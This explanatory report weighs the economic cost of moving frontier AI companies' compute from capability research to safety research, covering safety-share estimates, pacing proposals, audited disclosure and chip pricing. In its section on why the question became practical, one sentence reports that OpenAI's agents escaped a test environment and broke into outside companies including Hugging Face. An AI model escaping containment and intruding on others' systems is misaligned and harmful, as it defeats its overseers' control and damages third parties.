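# Weighing the economic cost of moving AI compute from capability research to safety research

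## What diverting AI compute to safety research means

Diverting compute to safety research is a proposal for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A company would take some of the computing power it now uses to make its models more capable and use it to make them less likely to cause harm. Supporters expect this to lower the chance of a catastrophe. But better models would arrive later, and so would their uses in business, science or medicine. An analyst can roughly estimate both effects and compare them.

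The companies concerned are the few that build frontier models, the most capable AI models. In the United States, these companies are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division.

### Compute and its three uses

Compute is the computing power of AI chips. Analysts measure it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), arithmetic operations, or money spent. Chips vary widely in performance, so the research group Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Its data centers had a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers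 such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

A frontier company uses its chips for three things. The first is capability research, which makes models more capable through experiments, training data generation, and training runs. It also involves a good deal of running existing models, because AI agents now do part of the research. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this AI-driven work took about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026.

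Safety research is meant to make models less likely to cause harm, either through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. Some of it needs a lot of compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, mentions both scientific work done ahead of time and work done while a model is running, such as better monitoring.

The remaining use is customer compute, which runs finished models for paying or outside users, a process engineers call inference. OpenAI serves around a billion people this way.

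A chip-hour can go to only one of these uses, even if the research it supports advances both safety and capability. A chip answering customers' questions cannot run an experiment in the same hour. A safety experiment may teach researchers something that also makes models more capable, a side effect called spillover. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work, which makes chip-hours hard to label as one or the other.

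Research chips sit idle between experiments, after failed jobs and while engineers look for bugs. Using those idle hours for safety research would cost almost nothing, but they are scattered, and a safety team would lose some of them to its own failed jobs and waiting time.

### Training runs and the rest of research

"Training compute" often refers only to the computation used in the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. That run follows a long and expensive period in which researchers test ideas at small scale, generate data and train models that the company never releases.

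Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' spending on research compute went to final training runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings revealed their research spending. The estimates have wide error bars because the companies did not publish what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu inferred it from the size of the models and assumed chip prices. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

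A company could obey a rule that covered only final training runs and still experiment at full speed with the other 80 or 90% of its research budget. Most proposals therefore concern all research compute, and some also cover customer compute. AI Futures Project, for example, would set minimum shares for safety and for customers across everything a company runs. This report also uses "capability research" broadly, to include experiments as well as final training runs.

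### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of the best other use that its owner gives up. Suppose a company has rented a block of chips for $1 million and moves it from its capability team to its safety team. The company still pays $1 million, but it gives up whatever the capability team would have learned. If it could also have sold the same hours to customers for $2 million, the opportunity cost is the value of the sale or of the capability research, whichever is greater.

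How much this matters depends on how scarce chips are. If there were plenty to rent at a steady price, a company could rent more for safety research without cutting its other work, and the cost would be the rent. But in 2026 supply is tight. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% by May, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

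Buying compute at short notice is expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for its stock-market listing, that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Together with a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, this turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. The company has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. A single company can get more chips by outbidding others, but the industry as a whole can't get more until manufacturers make them, so in the short run a large safety program has to take its compute from some other use.

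### Why the question became practical in 2026

A well-known open letter asked for a pause in AI development in 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to show the behavior that safety researchers worry about, so nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Today's models do show that behavior, and Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. If that is right, safety research can achieve more with the same compute now than in 2023.

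Over a few months, company leaders and staff came round to the idea of slowing down. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that the statement did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios'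 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei's September essay went further and called for slower capability gains now. Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, let alone under a plan from the company that was winning the race. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on the use of AI systems to build their successors.

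"Pacing" has many meanings, but the one proposed by IFP, a Washington think tank, is close to diverting compute to safety research. Under IFP's definition, companies should have incentives to move compute and staff out of a kind of automated AI research once it passes a danger threshold. Those resources would go either to customers and new applications or to research that makes further automation safer. The chips would keep running, but on different work. IFP was also cautious about the urgency. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its latest models had moved onto a faster trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August.

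### The steps of the analysis

An estimate of whether a diversion is worthwhile has seven steps.

1. Measure the diversion: how much compute moves, from which use, and for how long.
2. Price it, by asking what that compute was worth where it was.
3. Find the delay, meaning how much later new capabilities arrive when capability research has less compute.
4. Value the delay: what the economy loses by waiting.
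5. Estimate the risk removed, as a fall in the probability of a catastrophe.
6. Value that fall in money, starting from what people and governments already pay to prevent deaths.
7. Compare the cost with the benefit.

The fifth step is by far the weakest, because nobody has observed this kind of catastrophe or measured how well safety research prevents it. The comparison therefore ends with a break-even figure, which is the smallest reduction in the probability of catastrophe that would justify the program's cost. Readers can then judge whether the research is likely to achieve that reduction.

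### A worked example

All seven steps use the same example, with round, illustrative numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose US frontier companies together spend $200 billion a year on compute, with 50% going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. The program moves 10 percentage points from capability research to safety research for 18 months.

| Use of compute (illustrative) | Before, per year | During the program, per year |
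|---|---|---|
| Capability research | $100 billion (50%) | $80 billion (40%) |
| Safety research | $10 billion (5%) | $30 billion (15%) |
| Customers | $90 billion (45%) | $90 billion (45%) |
| Total | $200 billion | $200 billion |

The diversion comes to $20 billion a year, or $30 billion over the 18 months. Capability research loses a fifth of its compute, and safety research gets three times what it had. The proportional change is much larger for safety research because it starts with much less compute.

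The example's total of $200 billion is somewhat high for 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute this year, and at the end of 2025 it used about 28% of the chips that Epoch AI attributes to the five large US developers. If the other four pay as much per chip and the shares have held, all five spend about $176 billion, which makes the example's figure 14% too high. Both assumptions are uncertain, because Google may pay less for the many chips it designs itself, and the estimate of Google DeepMind's chip count alone ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

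Anthropic's accounts allow a partial check of the $176 billion figure. Its share of the chips would imply about $34 billion of compute spending this year. It reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter and was heading for $6 billion in the second, so to reach $34 billion it would need to spend about $12.5 billion in each of the last two. Its total operating costs in the third quarter, including salaries but excluding the donation charge, were about $15.5 billion. Compute spending of $12.5 billion would fit within that but leave only about $3 billion for everything else, which suggests that $176 billion may be a little high.

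Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies, would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026. This much larger figure sometimes appears in this context, but the money pays for data centers that will run for years, and much of their capacity goes to other cloud customers or to jobs such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The example counts only what frontier developers use in a year.

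The example holds the compute budget flat to keep the arithmetic simple. Ignoring growth is a bigger problem than the example's budget figure for this year. OpenAI's compute spending roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. A program that started in 2027 would probably face a budget well above $200 billion, so the same 10 percentage points would cost more.

The example's 55 to 45 split between research and customers is close to what the companies have reported. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on compute for customers that year, or 60 to 40. These figures are a year old and leave out Google, Meta and SpaceX.

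The 5% for safety research is the least certain input. It amounts to 9% of all research compute in the example, whereas Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its own research compute during a week in July. If the share were 6% at every company, safety research would start from $6.6 billion a year instead of $10 billion, and adding the same $20 billion would quadruple it.

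## Measuring how much compute goes to safety research

The size of a diversion is the share of compute that safety research gets under the program minus the share it would have had anyway, multiplied by total compute and by the program's length. In the worked example, which uses illustrative numbers, safety research rises from 5% to 15% of compute, a diversion of $30 billion.

An error in the starting share matters most when a program sets a target share instead of adding a fixed amount of compute. If safety research used only 6% of the example's research compute, its starting share would be 3.3% of all compute. Reaching 15% would then take $23.4 billion a year and about $35 billion in total, 17% more than in the example.

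Last year's share can also be the wrong baseline, because companies may expand safety research without any program. Suppose safety research would have grown from 5% to 8% of compute without the program. The program would then account for only seven of the ten extra percentage points, or $14 billion a year. An analyst who started from 5% would overstate both the program's cost and its benefit.

### Which chips count, and in what unit

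The share of compute that goes to safety research also depends on which chips are counted in the total. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own platforms, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the effect of counting the chips used for this at around 10 to 25% of a developer's compute. The developer may earn money from these chips without being able to switch them to research. When estimating the cost of moving compute to safety research, the sensible total is the compute that the company can reassign.

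Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab raise a different problem, because each gets its chips from a parent company that also runs advertising and recommendation systems. Epoch AI tries to exclude those systems but acknowledges that they are hard to separate from the lab's work. A parent company could make its lab's safety share look larger by counting some of the lab's other work as part of those systems.

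The measured share of compute going to safety also depends on the unit. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025, but OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had about three quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI at the end of that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have grown mostly late in the year, or may pay less for its chips. Similarly, a safety team that uses older, cheaper chips than the rest of its company has a larger share of chip-hours than of spending. The example uses money throughout, which makes the cost of the diversion easy to calculate but hides these differences.

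### Anthropic's 6%

The best public figure for safety research's starting share of compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. The company measured how much of its AI research is now done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. It chose compute partly because outsiders can check it, calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

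Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in the week of July 13 to 20. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the estimate rests on best-effort labels for that one week. Anthropic considers it conservative, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company did not count work that advanced both safety and capability, or a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers, which screen a model's use for danger. Including either would raise the figure, but Anthropic did not give the size of either.

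A single week is also a short sample. A big training run that starts that week lowers safety's share even if the safety team uses as many chips as before. An average over several months would be a better baseline, and Anthropic says it hopes to keep publishing these figures.

Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of the company's researchers could be larger than its 6% share of compute.

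The meaning of the 12% figure is less certain. EconoTimes reported it as AI-driven work's share of research compute, but IT之家 took it to be safety's share within that AI-driven work. If IT之家 is right, safety research gets twice as large a share of AI-driven work as of Anthropic's research overall. Both outlets agree on the 6%.

Some people measure safety's share of research by counting published papers instead. The forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found a clear downward trend in safety's share of Anthropic's published research. According to the post, though, safety's real share may not have changed, and capability researchers may just be publishing more of their work. Papers are a poor guide to compute in any case, because a study counts as one paper however much compute it used.

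### What the stock-market filing adds

The 6% is a share of research compute. Converting it to a share of all compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to research, which can be estimated roughly from Anthropic's stock-market filing. Gan calculates from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and 73% respectively, covered research, model development, internal use and free users.

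These figures are limits, and their categories differ slightly from the ones used here, which count free users as customers. The share going to research itself could therefore be below 73%. But the 2025 limit agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's estimate from press reports, which gave customers 40%.

If research took between 62 and 73% of Anthropic's compute, then safety's 6% share of research compute was about 4% of the total. Gan reports that the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, safety research would cost roughly $200 million to $250 million a quarter, or about $1 billion a year. This calculation combines one week of compute use with months of spending, so it gives only the order of magnitude. It suggests that the example's starting share of 5% is slightly high, at least for Anthropic.

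Anthropic does not keep accounts that would show how much of its compute goes to safety research. In its filing, the company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it plans as a total instead of job by job. It can therefore move chips between uses easily, but would have to build new records to show that it had done so.

There is no comparable safety figure for OpenAI, but its 2024 spending shows how much the safety share depends on what counts as research. A safety budget of $300 million would have been 6% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute that year, but more than 60% of the part spent on final training runs rather than experiments and other work. A company that compared its safety research with final runs alone would therefore report a share about ten times as large.

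### Proposed shares and their denominators

Proposals for safety compute come with percentages that look comparable but are shares of different things.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to making sure that AI systems much smarter than people would follow human intentions. The amount was fixed, so its share of the company's compute has shrunk as the total has grown. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of the first figure is about 2% of the second. The pledge may have covered more than that, since "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

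AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A research budget excludes compute used to serve customers. In the example, research compute is $110 billion a year, so a third of it is about $37 billion, or 18% of all compute. A research budget also includes salaries, so a company could meet part of the target by hiring people who use little compute.

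The minimums that AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 apply to all of a company's compute. At least 25% would go to safety research and at least 70% to outside customers, leaving no more than 5% for capability research. The 25% minimum is a much larger demand than a third of research compute. It comes to $50 billion a year in the example, and safety would get at least five sixths of the compute left for research after the customers' share.

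The group suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capability research. It also suggests pilots of between 5 and 20%. In the example, safety research already has 5%, so a 5% minimum would test the rules without moving any compute. At the other extreme, a customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause in capability research.

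In November, two members of the group, Larsen and Dean (2026), proposed a cap on capability research in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They set the cap at 15% of all compute when estimating the resulting delay, and at about 20% in a hypothetical example. In that example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and research with little effect on capability rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers because the cap includes no minimum for safety research.

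The table applies each rule to the example's $200 billion a year. For the research-budget target, it assumes that customers keep their $90 billion and that the whole third is safety compute.

| Rule | Share, and of what | Safety research per year (illustrative) | Capability research per year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any program | 5% of all compute to safety | $10 billion | $100 billion |
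| The worked example | 15% of all compute to safety | $30 billion | $80 billion |
| Bengio and colleagues | A third of research budgets to safety and ethical use | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| AI Futures Project, August | At least 25% of all compute to safety and 70% to customers | $50 billion or more | $10 billion or less |
| Larsen and Dean | At most 15% of all compute to capability research | No minimum | $30 billion or less |

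The worked example is therefore milder than all three recent proposals. It takes a fifth of the compute used for capability research, whereas the August minimums would take at least nine tenths.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess their controls. But Gan points out that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

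### What became of OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI made its 2023 pledge when it set up the Superalignment team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get compute. Later that month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never came close to getting the promised 20%.

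OpenAI described its promise differently. That summer Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI also told US senators that it had never meant the commitment for a single team.

The two accounts are hard to compare because they count different work as safety, and perhaps measure it against different totals. The reports suggest that OpenAI fell far short of its pledge if safety means only one team's work on controlling future systems. The share could be much higher if it includes every safety effort in the company, such as testing models before release and screening them for misuse. OpenAI published no baseline, schedule or definition of safety work for the pledge, and it released no breakdown at the time that would have let outsiders check either account.

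Analysts should count the compute that safety researchers actually use. A program that announces $30 billion of compute and delivers $10 billion displaces less capability research than planned, but it also improves safety less.

### Why the line is hard to draw

Even an honest company would have trouble sorting its research into safety and capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research and then became a standard step in making chatbots useful. Similarly, a study of why a model ignores instructions can help developers both control the model and sell it.

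Researchers can label work as safety research by its purpose or by its effect. A company can easily state a project's purpose, but a regulator would find it hard to check because the company knows far more about the project. AI Futures Project therefore thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capability research. The effect is closer to what matters, but nobody knows it for certain until the research is finished, and sometimes not until years later.

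A company's measured safety share can depend more on how it classifies mixed work, which serves both safety and capability research, than on how much pure safety work it does. For example, a company might spend 6% of its research compute on pure safety work and 20% on mixed work (an invented figure, since Anthropic did not publish one). Its safety share is 6% if mixed work counts as capability research and 26% if it counts as safety. The company could report a fourfold increase by reclassifying the mixed work, without reallocating any compute.

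The November proposal deals with this by counting all mixed work as capability work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the website that sets out the proposal in detail, defines capability compute as any compute that has a positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. Dean and Larsen admit there are many edge cases, but think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with compute that isn't counted as capability compute. Anthropic followed a similar rule when it left mixed work out of its 6% figure.

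This strict rule makes cheating harder, but it could also discourage useful safety work. Under a cap, a project that greatly improved safety and slightly improved capability would compete for the same limited compute as an ordinary training run. A company might drop it for work that is less useful but more certain to count as safety research. A looser rule would protect such projects but allow more capability spillover, which reduces the program's benefit.

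Whether to count monitoring as safety is also unsettled. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, the classifiers that check for misuse take 4% of compute before the cap and 11% after it. Research with little effect on capability takes the same shares, so counting both as safety would double the safety share. But classifiers protect the models already in use, whereas research may also produce methods that work on later ones.

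### Audited disclosure

One answer to these problems is to have companies report how they use their compute and let independent auditors check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development needs this, including plans that don't mention compute. For example, a company that agrees to delay a training run has to show that it is not doing the run on chips the auditors can't see. The auditors therefore have to check both that the compute they can see is used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute.

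Dean and Larsen describe a reporting system in which a company would log every job on its chips, including the hours, the chip type, the person responsible, the code and data involved, and which AI agent, if any, started the job. The agent's identity matters because agents now do much of this work. By Anthropic's own measure, its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

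The company would then convert the compute from its different chips into a common unit and use both AI and people to sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. It would list idle chips separately, including spares and new equipment not yet in use, so that it could not count them toward whichever category suited it. About every two weeks, it would publish the totals, the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

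Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random so that projects using more compute are more likely to appear. This sample would be good at catching widespread mislabeling. If a tenth of the compute labeled as outside capability research were really going to capability research, 30 independent draws would include at least one such project 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that the project was capability research.

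Gan cites earlier work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but separating safety research from capability research is harder. Auditors could therefore probably confirm the share of compute used to serve customers with more confidence than the share used for safety research, provided they also checked that customers' use was not feeding back into training. AI Futures Project would forbid companies to train on data from customers' use or to buy AI-generated data from outside.

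Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method would withstand strong pressure to misreport, but they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be larger than the entire share that safety research starts with in the example. It would matter much less for a cap that cut capability research from 50% of compute to 15%. Disclosure therefore seems better suited to enforcing a large cut in capability research than to measuring a small increase in safety research.

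Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', so they can verify its safety practices and monitor figures such as the compute split. IT之家 adds that Anthropic still regards the measurements as prototypes, and that comparing companies would require common methods and independent checks.

### Publishing what the safety compute produces

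AI Futures Project's August proposal is meant to make the safety label matter less. Companies could spend the safety minimum as they liked, provided they published the code and results, with limited exceptions. They could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. A company that used the compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share what it learned with all its competitors, which would give it little reason to use the compute that way. Auditors would mainly check that the work had been published, which is easier than judging its purpose.

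Safety researchers often need to experiment on a company's real models and production code. If the company had to publish all of that, it might give them older or simpler systems instead, which could make the research less useful. The group would therefore exempt some material in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for more exemptions, but the auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress still became public.

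Publication changes who benefits from capability progress but doesn't prevent that progress. If a safety project publishes a cheaper way to train models, every competitor gets the method, including those in other countries. The group would therefore adjust the rules while the minimum is still around 5%, and raise the minimum toward 25% only once the work seems to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress.

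It also proposes an alternative to publication. Auditors would confirm that the compute was going to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by applying any capability insights to its frontier models. The regulator would then adjust the minimum according to that estimate. This would keep production code private, but it requires the difficult judgment that the publication rule was meant to avoid.

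## Putting a price on the diverted compute

The worked example values the diverted compute at an illustrative $30 billion, which is what the companies pay for it. The same chip-hours could be worth much less or several times as much, depending on what would otherwise happen to them. An analyst can price a chip-hour at its cost in the company's accounts, at its price in the rental market, or at what customers would have paid for its output.

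### The cost in the company's accounts

For a company that owns its chips, the accounting cost of compute is depreciation, which is the purchase price spread over the chips' working life, plus the cost of power. Suppose, for illustration, that an H100 and its share of the server and building cost $40,000 and last five years, and that power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Depreciation is then about 91 cents an hour. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts, so power adds about 12 cents an hour. If the company rents its chips, the accounting cost is the rent. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid between $1.50 and $2.50 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024.

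Accounting cost shows how a program would affect a company's budget, but it is a poor measure of what the company gives up. Most of it is sunk, because the company has to pay it whether the chips are used for capability research or safety research. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cloud contracts run for between one and 20 years. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) cites the company's stock-market filing to show that it owes much of that money however little compute it uses.

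Some compute contracts are easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Only the next 90 days of rent are therefore sunk. If Anthropic kept the contract only to use the chips for safety research, the rent after those 90 days would be a real cost of that research.

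Many of Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave with little or no notice. If enough of them left, the company would have idle chips it had already paid for. Using those chips for safety research would add little cost beyond electricity, even though the accounts would show the same cost per hour as before.

### The rental price

The rental price is the right one to use when a company can rent more chips at that price or rent out its own. In mid-October 2026, an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives much higher prices for Nvidia's newer chips in late November, at $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300.

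The B200's higher performance explains part of that difference. Epoch AI counts the GB200, a close relative of the B200, as 2.53 H100s. On that basis, the B200 costs about $3.76 per H100-equivalent hour, still over a third more than the H100's transaction price. The comparison is rough because the dates and price measures differ.

The price gap between new and old chips has also widened. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. The median for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and older chips became cheaper. The listings change from month to month, which may explain some of the widening. Still, a program that takes new chips from a training run costs more per hour than one that gives safety researchers older chips.

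When chips are scarce, even the current rental price can understate the cost of diverting compute. In June 2026, CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported that providers had sold out of chips for rent on demand. A company that can't replace a chip-hour at the quoted price loses more than that price when it gives one up.

Anthropic's purchases suggest how much more. Its SpaceX deal covers a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Counting only the first data center, the price would be $5.71 per H100-equivalent hour. The extra chips make the real price lower, but Epoch AI thinks it may include a large premium. The research firm Sacra reported that Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter. About half of that, $5 billion, was for expensive short-term compute, which the company presumably expected to be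 worth at least what it paid.

### What customers would have paid

If a chip would otherwise have served customers, its opportunity cost is the revenue it would have earned. Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar spent on that compute.

That ratio probably excludes compute used by free users, because $2.4 billion matches the share that Gan calculates for paying customers alone. Dividing the same revenue by all of Anthropic's compute spending, including research, gives $1.82. Revenue per dollar of compute used by all customers, paying and free, was therefore between $1.82 and $6.80.

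Companies that serve freely downloadable models earn much less per dollar of compute. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that these companies charged less than twice the rental cost of the chips. Any cloud company can offer such a model, so competition keeps the price close to cost. Anthropic doesn't face this kind of competition for its own models, although customers can switch to another company's.

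A company can't avoid the loss by producing more before the program starts. It sells its models' output in tokens, short pieces of text that buyers use up as the model produces them. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) points out that nobody can store or resell them.

### Why extra compute earns less than average

The $6.80 is an average, but the cost of diverting compute depends on marginal revenue, which is the revenue from the last chip-hours sold. To sell more, a company usually has to lower its price, even for customers who would have paid the old one.

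Economists calculate marginal revenue as the price times (1 − 1/*e*), where *e* is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Gan cites short-run estimates for tokens just above one. With an illustrative elasticity of 1.1, an extra sale brings in only 9% of the price, which would reduce the $6.80 to about 62 cents. With an elasticity of 2, it would be $3.40. A single company probably faces a higher elasticity than the whole market, because its customers can switch to competitors.

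The formula also assumes that the company has to cut its price to find more buyers. If customers are already waiting at the current price, an extra chip-hour sells for the full amount. This may often be true of Anthropic, which states in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity. But about a fifth of its revenue comes from sources other than business customers who pay by use. Individual subscribers, for example, pay nothing extra when they use the model more, at least until they move to a more expensive plan.

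Anthropic's quarterly accounts give a rough check. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, though growth slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $1.25 of extra revenue, compared with average revenue of $2.08 per dollar of compute in the second quarter.

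This $1.25 is a rough measure of marginal revenue. It is too low as an estimate for customer compute, because some of the extra compute went to research. It could also be too high, because some of the extra revenue may have come from better models or higher prices instead of more chips.

### Counting each chip-hour once

If a company buys extra chips for safety research, the cost is the price of the chips. Capability research and customers keep the compute they had, so nothing else is lost. If the company moves chips it already has, the cost is the value of what those chips would otherwise have produced. Only one of these costs applies to any given chip, so adding them together would overstate the total.

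For example, if chips rent for $1 million and would have earned $2 million from customers, moving them to safety research costs $2 million. Adding the rent would wrongly raise the figure to $3 million.

Including both lost sales and lost research in the cost of a chip-hour would also be double counting, as would charging a program for both replacement chips and the delay that those chips prevent. The total can therefore include either the $30 billion purchase price or the economic loss from delayed capabilities, but not both.

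A program can still combine the two methods by using them for different chips. If it buys $12 billion of extra compute a year and moves another $8 billion worth from capability research, its annual cost is $12 billion plus the value of the output lost by moving the existing compute.

### The company's loss and society's

A company that diverts compute loses the revenue it would have earned, and society also loses consumer surplus, the benefit customers get beyond what they pay. A programmer who pays $10 for AI work worth $50 to them gets a surplus of $40, which doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

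Gan's model can show how much this matters, although it contains no prices. It assumes that customers' total benefit grows with the square root of the compute serving them, so the last unit is worth half as much as the average one. Suppose, for illustration, that customers' share of compute fell from 45% to 35% and the price rose until demand matched the remaining supply. Total benefit and revenue would each fall by about 12%. Because revenue is half of total benefit under this assumption, the company would lose half as much as society.

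Higher prices would mostly eliminate the uses customers valued least. If the company imposed usage limits instead, customers might lose valuable and trivial uses alike. In the same example, a cut that fell evenly on all uses would remove 22% of the total benefit, nearly twice as much as higher prices would.

Society can also lose less than the company does. If a customer switches to a competitor with spare chips, the first company loses a sale but the customer may lose very little. Customers would have less opportunity to switch if every frontier company diverted compute at the same time.

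Only part of a high rental price is a cost to society. If the rent doubles while the cost of making and running the chips stays the same, the increase goes to their owner as profit. The cost to society is what another user would have done with the chips, or the labor and materials needed to make more.

### Whether enough extra chips are available

At $2.74 an hour, the example's $20 billion a year would rent about 830,000 H100s running continuously. That is roughly half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but only about 5% of the 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating worldwide. The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the worldwide total, which had tripled in a year, so 830,000 isn't an impossibly large number of chips to rent.

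Getting new chips in time is harder. CFi.CN reported in June that buyers of 1,000 chips had to wait 12 to 15 months. If a company placed such an order on the first day of an 18-month program, it would have the chips for only the last three to six months, and they would supply at most a third of the planned chip-hours. A program that relied on new chips would have to order them more than a year before it began.

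A company in a hurry can instead outbid other users for existing chips. Anthropic's short-term purchases in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of $20 billion, as much as the whole example requires. For chips obtained this way, the rental price is a reasonable estimate of the cost to society, as long as the user who lost them wasn't willing to pay more.

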